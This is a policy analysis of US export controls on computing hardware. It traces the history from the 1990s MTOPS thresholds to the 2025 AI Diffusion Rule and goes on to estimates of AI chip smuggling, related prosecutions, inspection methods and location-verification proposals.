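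The government set the limits by forecasting the market. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected one of 6,100 that autumn. A computer with four of those would reach about 24,000, and an eight-processor machine due in early 2001 would reach 26,000. The administration set the limit just above that, at 28,000. The White House said this level would be enforceable "for the next six months", but President Clinton tripled it less than five months later.

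A limit set this way follows what companies sell, regardless of the military risk. The national security agencies had found no clear line between militarily useful and harmless amounts of computing power. Congress nevertheless required the president to assess the military uses at each new limit. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) counted 172 known military applications that ran at up to 28,000 MTOPS. The president's report discussed 22 of them.

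The forecasts could also overshoot. The administration justified the 2002 limit by predicting that computers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would soon be widely available. GAO found that only one of ten companies it surveyed had such a computer, according to IT World Canada. So for a time, Chinese buyers could get, without a licence, machines that few American customers could buy.

### Many slow computers in place of a fast one

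Raising the limits more carefully would not have solved the problem of clustering. GAO reported in 2000 that people had linked readily available computers into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine. Each computer in such a cluster could be exported without a licence, and many were sold in ordinary shops. The Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security". An Indian computing centre on the Entity List was already advertising a design of this kind.

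Officials at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were fairly easy to build but laborious to run, because without a manufacturer's software the owner had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Some calculations also ran badly when split among machines with slow links. Still, the system that IBM's subsidiary sold to Arzamas-16 in 1996 was essentially a cluster. Arms Control Today puts its capability at 10,000 MTOPS, presumably for the whole network.

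MTOPS was a poor measure even of single computers. It depended mainly on a processor's clock rate and left out how fast data moved between the processor and memory. According to participants at a 1997 government and industry meeting, a computer's real performance could differ from its score by a factor of two.

In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a replacement measure of computer performance, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adopted it the following April. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, rates computers in weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second. A better score for each computer still leaves out how many computers the buyer links together, and GAO had already found that none of three alternatives studied by a Commerce advisory committee would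 deal with clusters.

### Thresholds and clusters in the AI chip rules

AI chip thresholds also become outdated. The main TPP threshold of 4,800 now covers some video-game cards, and in 2026 BIS eased restrictions on selling China chips with up to about four times that score. Like MTOPS, TPP doesn't measure memory speed, so BIS has to limit that separately.

But BIS is under less pressure to raise its thresholds than Clinton was. In 1999 the controlled speeds were about to become standard in computers that many companies would sell in large numbers. Advanced AI chips have so few foreign suppliers that BIS can keep an old threshold without expecting those suppliers to replace every lost sale. When it relaxes a threshold, it is responding to the market less than it is making a choice about trade and security.

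Clustering is less of a problem for controls on AI chips than it was for the 1995 computer rules, even though every large model already runs on a cluster. The Russian laboratory needed 16 computers and two switches. A chip with a TPP just under 1,600 escapes both of BIS's main tests but is only a tenth as powerful as an H100, so a buyer would need about 99,000 of them to match 10,000 H100s on paper. The buyer would also need far more electricity, servers and links, and would probably lose more of the theoretical speed.

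Clustering still works when the permitted chip is nearly as good as the forbidden one, as was the case with the H800 until BIS controlled it. The 1995 rules did not limit how many permitted computers a country could buy, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 capped the total computing power that most countries could import.

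## The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, with its caps on imported computing power, on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### Three tiers and eighteen partners

Before the rule, American companies could sell AI chips to much of the world without a licence, but they needed one for sales to China and other countries of concern, and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Under the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement to every country and exempted the sales it considered safe.

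Companies based in 18 favoured partners could keep buying chips freely as long as they certified that they would not pass them to companies from outside the group or rent them to such companies for training the largest models. The partners were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS said it had chosen places whose governments guarded against diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served American and allied interests.

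China, Russia, Iran and the other countries in Group D:5, along with Macau, remained under a presumption of denial. The remaining countries were in the middle tier, including Poland, Israel, India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland. A company's tier depended on where it was headquartered as well as where it operated, so a Polish cloud company could not get the exemption by building in Germany.

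### How much a middle-tier country could buy

BIS capped each middle-tier country at 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Dividing by the H100's score gives the number of chips:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

A buyer could also get chips by other routes that did not count towards this cap:

| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit in TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
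| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Ordinary licences, if the government signed an agreement | up to 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| National validated end user, per company per country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per company per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Small orders needed no licence, although the seller had to notify BIS. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the overwhelming majority of chip orders were this small. For larger orders, the seller had to apply for a licence, which BIS would normally grant until the country reached its cap and refuse after that. A government could double its country's cap by agreeing to align its export control, technology security and clean energy policies with those of the United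 States.

A validated end user is a company that BIS has vetted in advance, so its suppliers do not need a licence for each shipment. National status covered one country and was open to any company from outside the forbidden group. BIS raised the limit eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, but set it about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

Only companies from the United States and the 18 partner countries could get universal status. One approval let them build almost anywhere, provided they kept at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and the partner countries and put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have placed up to 250,000 across the middle tier, with at most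 70,000 in any one country.

For the industry as a whole, these percentages roughly matched the existing distribution of capacity. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites industry data showing that over half of AI data-centre capacity was in the United States and over three-quarters was in the top tier. Individual companies could still exceed the limits. Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have taken it over the 7% limit.

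Because BIS set the country cap in TPP, the number of chips it allowed would have fallen as chips improved. CSIS estimates that 50,000 H100s are equivalent to about 22,000 of NVIDIA's B200 chips, or 13,200 of the later GB300. The cap would have stayed the same for three years while American companies kept building.

### A data centre in Warsaw

Suppose a Polish cloud company wants to install 60,000 H100s in Warsaw by the end of 2026, and other Polish buyers have already used 10,000 of the country's allowance. Ordinary licences could supply at most 39,900 chips, and small orders in 2025 and 2026 would add 3,400, leaving the company almost 17,000 short. If the Polish government signed an agreement, the country's remaining allowance would rise to 89,800, enough for the whole order, but the company would have to wait for the governments to negotiate the agreement.

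National validated status would solve the problem without using any of Poland's allowance, since the limit for each company was already about 120,000 H100s in early 2026. To qualify, the company would have to meet a long list of conditions:

- It would have to remove advanced chips and networking equipment made by Chinese companies from its supply chain.
- Server rooms could have no windows, and the site would need either constant guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
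- Staff with unescorted access would need vetting, and anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or armed forces would be excluded.
- Twice a year, the company would report its chips and customers to BIS.
- It would have to show that it could prove the chips had not left Poland, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

BIS might also want assurances from the Polish government first. One paragraph of the rule made a government agreement a condition of national status, while another provided only that the US government might seek one.

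The company could instead lease its building to an American cloud provider with universal status. A provider with a million H100s could put 70,000 in Poland after giving BIS 180 days' notice. CSIS expected many data-centre owners to lease, because they had borrowed heavily and could not afford to leave buildings empty while awaiting approval.

Keeping the chips under American ownership would give Washington more lasting leverage than selling them, but would also leave more American property abroad. Data-centre owners in the Gulf would have had the same incentive to lease.

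### Why BIS wanted the caps

Chinese companies had been using foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries where sales needed no licence. BIS wanted to examine large orders before they shipped, wherever they were going. Caps would also leave fewer surplus chips in third countries for smugglers to buy. According to Defense One (2025), a senior White House official put the American lead over China in AI models at six to 18 months.

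BIS also wanted to keep the training of the most advanced models in trusted countries. Training produces a model's parameters, which the rule calls weights. Training takes thousands of chips and several months, but a thief can quickly copy the finished weights anywhere. Validated end users needed permission to train a model using more than 10^26 operations in a middle-tier country, or for a company based in one. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of models that large, unless the developer had published them. Customers in the middle tier could still use the models over the internet. BIS argued that spreading the technology in stages would give it time to understand the risks of each generation.

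The country cap alone would not have kept anyone below 10^26 operations. At peak speed, the 49,900 H100s allowed under the cap could perform that many in about 23 days, though a real training run would take longer. But many buyers would have shared each country's chips, and BIS expected the leading developers to keep multiplying the size of their clusters every year.

The caps were also meant to encourage better security. BIS wrote that they would push companies to meet the conditions for validated status, and governments could raise the caps by tightening their own controls. *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, from the research institute IAPS, called control of computing hardware the most promising way to steer AI towards America and its partners. The AI developer Anthropic also supported the rule, saying it would help keep powerful AI infrastructure from China.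 Anthropic had a commercial interest in the restrictions because it develops its models in the United States and competes with Chinese developers.

### Allies in the middle tier

The rule divided both NATO and the European Union. Of NATO's 32 members, 19 were in the middle tier, including Poland, the Baltic states, Greece, Portugal and Turkey, while neutral Ireland was in the top tier. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Polish foreign policy institute PISM counted 17 of the EU's 27 members among the restricted countries. The European Commission told Washington in the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

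Poland protested most loudly. PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* reports that the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said Washington had not informed Poland in advance and did not understand that Poland was a loyal ally. A Polish AI entrepreneur, quoted in Small Wars Journal (2025), said the rule might be "the greatest allied betrayal since World War II". The Polish IT society PTI, in its *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025), asked for top-tier status to confirm Poland's role as a close ally, mentioning the country's purchases of American weapons and its service in Iraq and Afghanistan.

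These complaints treated the tiers as a measure of American commitment, and so expressed the fear of abandonment that Snyder describes. BIS had used different criteria. CSIS thought BIS had left out otherwise dependable allies because it doubted their export enforcement or saw them as diversion risks. A loyal ally can have weak enforcement, as Japan and Norway did in the 1980s.

That answer falls short because BIS did not explain it to the countries concerned. Poland's deputy digital minister, Standerski, said the outgoing administration could not give a specific reason for putting Poland in the middle tier, according to a news report carried by Froggyweb. The rule also did not set out what a country had to do to move up. CSIS recommended clear requirements for promotion and an intermediate tier with higher caps.

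PISM expected no noticeable short-term effect on Poland, although the limits could later hinder its development of advanced models. In Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025), Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist who had led a state AI research centre, took the message to be that middle-tier countries should forget about building their own superintelligence. His reading was largely correct, since BIS intended to keep those countries about a generation behind.

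### Whether China could fill the gap

NVIDIA called the rule "sweeping overreach" that would stifle innovation. According to The Express Tribune, Oracle and NVIDIA were among the critics who argued that it could push countries elsewhere. Both companies stood to lose sales, but their concern was also strategic, because countries that could not get enough American chips might buy Chinese ones and be slow to switch back. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* illustrates the cost of switching with Britain's 2020 ban on Huawei's 5G equipment, which cost $650 million and was expected to take seven years to carry out.

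In early 2025, China had few AI chips to spare. CSIS cites an estimate that Huawei's Ascend 910B could perform 280–400 trillion operations per second, compared with 2,250 trillion for NVIDIA's best chip. It also cites a projection that China would produce 1.8 million 910Bs and newer 910Cs by the end of the year, while American companies would install 14.3 million AI chips in the United States alone. To match one country's cap of 49,900 H100s, China would have had to supply about 125,000–175,000 Ascend 910Bs, or 7–10% of that projected output, which Chinese AI companies wanted for themselves.

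China could not have replaced American suppliers across the middle tier in 2025, although it could have supplied a few favoured customers. CSIS warned that China might narrow the gap with time and state money. It was more worried that wealthy middle-tier countries would develop their own modest chips and rely on freely published models, many of them Chinese. France's Plan Calcul had a similar aim in the 1960s and failed to end the country's dependence on American technology. An AI chip is even harder to make than a 1960s computer, but a country that uses published models has less need to train its own.

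Washington could also discourage purchases of Chinese chips directly. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export rules because, according to the law firm O'Melveny, it thought the chips had probably been designed or made with American technology. A middle-tier country that turned to Huawei could therefore still have come into conflict with the United States.

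### The decision not to enforce the rule

On 7 May 2025, Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) reported that the administration would drop the rule and was working on another scheme. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officially announced the decision six days later in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule. Although BIS announced this as a rescission, it still had to publish a regulation to make it formal.

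BIS said the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The last objection repeated the allies' complaint almost exactly. Kessler promised an "inclusive strategy" towards trusted countries.

Some critics of the rule, including the Carnegie Endowment (2025), wanted to keep the tiers. Carnegie recommended better terms for India, Israel and Poland, a stronger effort against smuggling, and more use of chips as leverage. Trump officials were discussing agreements with individual governments, which would let them link chips to trade negotiations. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* warned that separate deals could fragment the controls and make it easier to divert chips to China.

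By late July the administration was considering not replacing the rule, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025). When reports later suggested that the administration might bring back a similar system, the Commerce Department denied it and called the old rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

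### Leverage from a rule that never applied

No one can know how partners would have behaved under the caps, but their governments knew the terms for four months and could have started changing their policies in the hope of better treatment.

Poland mostly lobbied for better access. Gawkowski raised the matter with Vice President JD Vance at a summit in Paris in February, and the next month Standerski saw "a big chance" of reaching the top tier. The Washington Times (2025), in an article sympathetic to the opposition, reports that the presidential candidate Karol Nawrocki also argued for better access during a visit to Washington in May. These appeals relied mainly on Poland's value as an ally and less on its export controls, which BIS said it was judging.

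Four months is too short to conclude that the incentives would have failed. Passing new export laws and replacing Chinese equipment both take longer. Governments also had reason to wait, because a new president had taken office and BIS was accepting comments until the day the rule was due to apply. Waiting was risky, since CSIS thought the Trump administration was more likely than not to keep and expand the rule.

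The caps would have given Washington little leverage over most countries. A government that did nothing would still have had access to 49,900 H100s, and few governments needed more. CSIS found only four middle-tier countries with more than a gigawatt of planned AI data-centre capacity. Malaysia and India were among those with the most to lose, because they could previously buy chips without a licence.

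Under the rule, Washington would have lost leverage in the Gulf, where every purchase of advanced chips already needed a licence. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could have placed small orders without a licence and expected approval for larger orders up to the cap. The Emirates had spent months negotiating with Washington over chips before the rule appeared, so case-by-case licensing gave Washington leverage even without caps.

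Publishing the caps made access more predictable, but it also limited what Washington could demand for the first 49,900 chips. Under separate agreements, Washington could set conditions on every chip, but each partner could also bargain, and the wealthiest could ask for far more chips than the cap would have allowed.

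## Diverted chips and rented computing in Southeast Asia

After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, most companies in Singapore and Malaysia could buy American AI chips without a licence. Chinese users could use these chips by smuggling them out, buying them through subsidiaries or renting time in data centres there. Smuggling is the best documented of the three because it is a crime and leaves court records. Renting was mostly legal, and nobody had to report it.

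### How many chips smugglers moved

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). It multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sold in a year. Journalists had counted the sellers and asked some of them about their stock, but both numbers were very uncertain. The model allowed for roughly 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year, which gives a total anywhere from about 7,800 to 1.8 million chips. CNAS therefore ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges.

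CNAS also looked at online listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It called these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips that they do not have or that other sellers are also offering.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about as much computing power as the American developer xAI had at the time, and 13 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary middle-tier country import under licence in three years. The estimate combines an updated version of the CNAS count of sellers with a second method, which adds up all publicly alleged cases of diversion, reduces the total for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and then scales it up for undetected smuggling.

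Estimates of the total number of diverted chips depend most on the assumed share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators have found 100,000 diverted chips, a detection rate of 25% implies a total of 400,000, while 10% implies a million and 80% implies 125,000. Epoch AI considers all three rates plausible.

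Two cases also account for 252,000 of the list's total of about 282,000 H100 equivalents. One, a criminal case over servers made by the American company Supermicro, was undecided when Epoch AI published its analysis. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that prosecutors have not charged. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

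A third estimate, from an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, put the total by the end of 2025 at 452,000 H100 equivalents. This is well within Epoch AI's range, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both estimates are partly based on the CNAS model.

Customs records provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents. The sixfold difference suggests that smuggling through Malaysia alone was large. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and not every server contains a controlled chip, but these factors can't easily explain a gap this wide.

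### Three sets of prosecutions

The largest American case began in March 2026. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and two Taiwanese citizens, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. Prosecutors allege that the three sold servers to a Southeast Asian company that claimed to be buying them for itself, and that most of the servers went on to China. According to Fortune (2026), the company had become Supermicro's 11th-largest customer by fiscal year 2024, when it spent $99.7 million.

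The indictment puts the company's purchases at about $2.5 billion but specifies only $510 million worth of servers as having reached China, in April and May 2025. Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty, and Tom's Hardware reports that the judge set the trial for 2 November 2026. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers, and the case has grown since. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that one of them, Alan Wei Zhaolun, former chief executive of the Aperia group, faces 11 charges. Police say that he and two others told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would use the servers itself, and that he spent more than S$38 million of the proceeds on a house. Wei and the companies are contesting all the charges.

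Four firms had been added by July 2026, when Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026) reported that police had seized S$56 million in assets. On 13 November, Singapore charged a fifth person, a company director, with 41 counts over the purchase of 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Epoch AI's list attributes about 10,000 H100s, worth $250 million, to Aperia.

Fraud is easier to prove than smuggling because the court does not have to decide where the servers ended up. Singapore's government traced them as far as Malaysia but said in 2025 that it did not know their final destination. A fraud conviction would therefore show that the buyers lied, but not that China received the chips.

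Some American defendants have already admitted guilt, including the company Hao Global, which made a plea deal over an estimated 1,776 H100s that reached China. American policy has complicated other cases. According to CyberScoop, on the same day in December 2025 that prosecutors argued that Chinese access to advanced chips would undermine national security, President Trump announced that he would let NVIDIA sell China the H200, one of the chips in question. A judge in a Houston smuggling case then ordered the government to produce White House communications about its China policy. The judge withdrew the order in June 2026 while postponing the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

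### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed shows how hard it is to tell a smuggler from an ordinary cloud company. The company, founded in Singapore in 2023, runs data centres in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that by November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips worth at least $4.6 billion. NVIDIA's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, which left about 50,000 unaccounted for.

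Bloomberg's figures do not show what happened to those 50,000. The company may have sent them to China, stored them somewhere NVIDIA did not visit, or sold them to another buyer in the region. US Senator Tom Cotton treated the case as diversion in an October 2025 letter to the Commerce Department. Cotton's office (2025) called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, which it described as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. NVIDIA denied that Megaspeed had ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

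The Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) reports the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against Megaspeed or NVIDIA as of 11 November 2026.

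The joint statement followed a week of news about NVIDIA's chief executive and an alleged Chinese spy, which AFP's *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026) describes as a scandal. Megaspeed says it has cooperated with inspections, and CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that it has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. On 13 November Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether Megaspeed's local unit, SpeedMatrix, had re-exported any chips.

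Whether Megaspeed broke American law depends on where its chips went and who owns the company. If it sent chips to China without a licence, it broke the law. If it kept them in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese companies, it generally did not, unless a customer was on a sanctions list or planned a forbidden use. According to Thairath, American investigators are examining Megaspeed's ownership structure, and if its ultimate parent is in China, the sales to Megaspeed should have needed licences even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

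### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries

That licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad, which dated from November 2023, was in doubt for a year. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the part covering the most powerful chips into a different section of the export rules and made it part of a worldwide licence requirement. When BIS shelved the Diffusion Rule, it did not say what would happen to the older requirement.

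On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. It argued that the requirement for Chinese-owned companies had lapsed, so they could legally buy the best American chips for use in most countries outside China. Two days later the Bureau of Industry and Security published guidance that the requirement still applied, because it was older than the Diffusion Rule and the bureau's decision covered only what that rule had added.

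Hawkins reports in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* that the administration was divided. A BIS official said there had never been a loophole and anyone who had sold without a licence had broken the law. Other officials believed such sales had been legal until the guidance appeared. NVIDIA said its partners had always acted as if the requirement applied. Separate controls apply to NVIDIA's and AMD's own sales to Chinese customers, so the memo's argument concerned the companies that build their chips into servers. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the requirement covered servers containing these chips.

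BIS's reading fits the policy, since the administration had not announced any plan to let Chinese subsidiaries buy freely. But a server company reading the rules in 2025 had good reason to be confused. That confusion would help it in court, because prosecutors in a criminal export case must prove that the defendant knowingly broke the law.

There is little evidence of how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought. Some companies applied for licences to ship chips to the Chinese company Alibaba in Malaysia, which suggests they thought licences were required. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote that Chinese companies had bought chips "very likely at scale", according to Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. One source in the chip supply chain put the number in the hundreds of thousands, Quartz (2026) reports. If that is right, subsidiaries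 may have acquired about as many chips as smugglers did, and Epoch AI's estimate would include none of the subsidiaries' chips. But Hawkins reports that it was unclear whether any such sales had taken place, and neither McGuire nor the source is known to have published supporting documents.

The guidance did little about chips that had already arrived, because BIS said that genuine data-centre operators could keep using and servicing them until further notice. A Chinese subsidiary that had bought chips in Malaysia before 31 May could therefore keep running them, but would need a licence to buy more.

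### Renting from foreign data centres

American cloud companies had no general duty to tell BIS who their customers were, so public evidence about rented computing is much weaker than evidence about chip smuggling.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies sold about 20 million H100 equivalents from 2022 to 2025 and that about 9 million of them are available to rent commercially worldwide, which sets an upper limit on what Chinese customers could rent. If they used a tenth of that, they would have 900,000 H100 equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled. The tenth is only an illustration, and the real share could be far smaller because Western customers compete for the same machines.

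ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total computing at about 2.7 million H100 equivalents, including rented Western computing. A colleague estimated demand at 2.8 million by adding up the workloads of Chinese companies, but said the method involved a lot of guesswork. ChinaTalk argues that the American government cannot know how China uses the rented computing unless it makes cloud companies identify their customers.

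### Diverted chips as a share of the total

How much smuggling matters depends on how much computing power China had from other sources. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100 equivalents that it had imported legally or made itself. The share that came from smuggling is then

smuggled ÷ (smuggled + 1.2 million)

The median estimate gives a share of 0.66 ÷ 1.86, or about 35%. ChinaTalk's total gives a lower share because it includes rented computing. If that total contains ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate of 452,000, about 2.25 million H100 equivalents came from sources other than smuggling.

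The smuggled share of chips sold to Southeast Asia is harder to calculate because the region's purchases are not reliably known. The last two columns below are calculated by assuming that Southeast Asian buyers received 5% or 10% of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide, and that all the smuggled chips passed through those buyers. The second assumption is a simplification, although companies in the region account for about 95% of the chips on Epoch AI's list of alleged cases.

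| Smuggled by end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Share of China's computing, Epoch AI's base | Share of China's computing, ChinaTalk's base | Share of region's purchases if it bought 5% of world sales | Share if it bought 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 19% | 11% | 29% | 15% |
| 660,000 | 35% | 23% | 66% | 33% |
| 1,600,000 | 57% | 42% | 160% | 80% |

The 160% figure is impossible, so if smugglers moved 1.6 million chips, either the region bought well over 5% of the world's chips or many of the smuggled chips came by other routes. Even the lowest estimate means that at least one in seven of the chips the region bought ended up in China.

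Smuggling probably supplied between a tenth and a half of China's computing power. The controls still had some effect, because smuggled chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's normal support. China would also have bought many more chips without the controls.

### Enforcement in Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore drew suspicion partly because of how NVIDIA reports its sales. NVIDIA billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, but Fortune (2025) cites a senior Singaporean official who said that chips shipped there made up less than 1% of NVIDIA's revenue. NVIDIA put the share at 2%. Many international companies have invoices sent to Singapore and chips sent elsewhere, so the gap between billing and shipments is not in itself a sign of smuggling.

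Singapore and Malaysia, which have no defence treaties with the United States, used their own rules rather than simply enforcing American law. Singapore relied on its fraud law. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring exporters of high-performance American AI chips to obtain a permit and give 30 days' notice before shipping, according to Fortune (2025). Both countries' data centres needed a steady supply of American chips, which gave them more reason to cooperate than the European governments that ordered their companies to defy American controls on the Siberian pipeline in 1982. But cooperation could also strain relations with China, a major trading partner of both. In June 2025 Beijing had told Malaysia that it wanted to work with countries in the region to keep trade open.

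The permit rule gives Malaysian customs a record of legal exports and makes it a Malaysian offence to export chips without a permit. It does not stop a smuggler who mislabels the goods, and it does not apply to chips that stay in Malaysia and serve Chinese customers remotely. In November 2026 the ministry was still trying to find out whether SpeedMatrix had sent any chips abroad.

### Inspecting data centres

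BIS needs the host government's cooperation to visit a foreign buyer. Its investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024, but it did not carry out an on-site check until June 2025. American officials inspected 104 of the 390 fast computers exported to tier 3 countries in the first year of the 1997 law, whereas Megaspeed alone imported 136,000 chips.

Inspectors do not need to see every chip, however. If 37% of a company's chips are missing, as Bloomberg's numbers suggest for Megaspeed, an inspector who asks to see ten chips chosen at random by serial number will find at least one missing about 99% of the time:

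1 − 0.63^10 ≈ 0.99

Small losses are much harder to catch. If 1% of the chips are missing, an inspector who makes ten checks has less than a 10% chance of finding a gap, and would need about 300 checks for a 95% chance. The method also fails if the operator can choose what the inspector sees. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors.

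CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* recommends monitoring the supply chain. Under its proposal, the government would certify chip distributors, require them to use approved shipping companies and replace paper documents with digital waybills. These measures could prevent forged paperwork early in a chip's journey, but would do less to stop a certified buyer from reselling chips later.

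### Verifying where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. In the usual proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be.

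Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal takes at least 3 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to a chip there and back. Hainan, the nearest part of China, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so the round trip takes at least 20 milliseconds. A chip that replies to Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres, and therefore outside China. A slower reply doesn't establish where the chip is, because a nearby chip may have a poor connection.

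The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that smuggling is rampant. NVIDIA has publicly opposed building remote controls into its chips, arguing that hackers could also use any hidden means of access. A location check is much less intrusive than a remote off-switch, but customers may not trust the manufacturer to add only a location check.

There are practical objections too. A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet, and BIS would then have to decide whether the unresponsive chip was stolen, broken or in storage. A thief who extracted the secret key could use it to respond from another machine. Chips already abroad would need a software update, which their owners could refuse to install. Even so, a company that lost contact with 50,000 chips would have to explain itself within days, whereas Megaspeed's shortfall took years to come to light.

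Location checks do not prevent developers from renting chips remotely. A chip in Malaysia would pass every check even if a developer in Shenzhen were renting it to train a model.

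## Chips for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Companies in the Gulf needed Washington's approval to buy AI chips, while companies in Malaysia did not. In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement to Country Group D:4, the missile technology list, which then included both the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. It kept enforcing the requirement there after it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. Both countries wanted large AI industries, so Washington could ask for something in return for each licence.

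### G42 gives up Huawei

The UAE's main AI company is G42, in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 had bought servers from Huawei, did business with the Chinese genomics company BGI, and owned about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that American officials had warned G42 that China might be using it for espionage.

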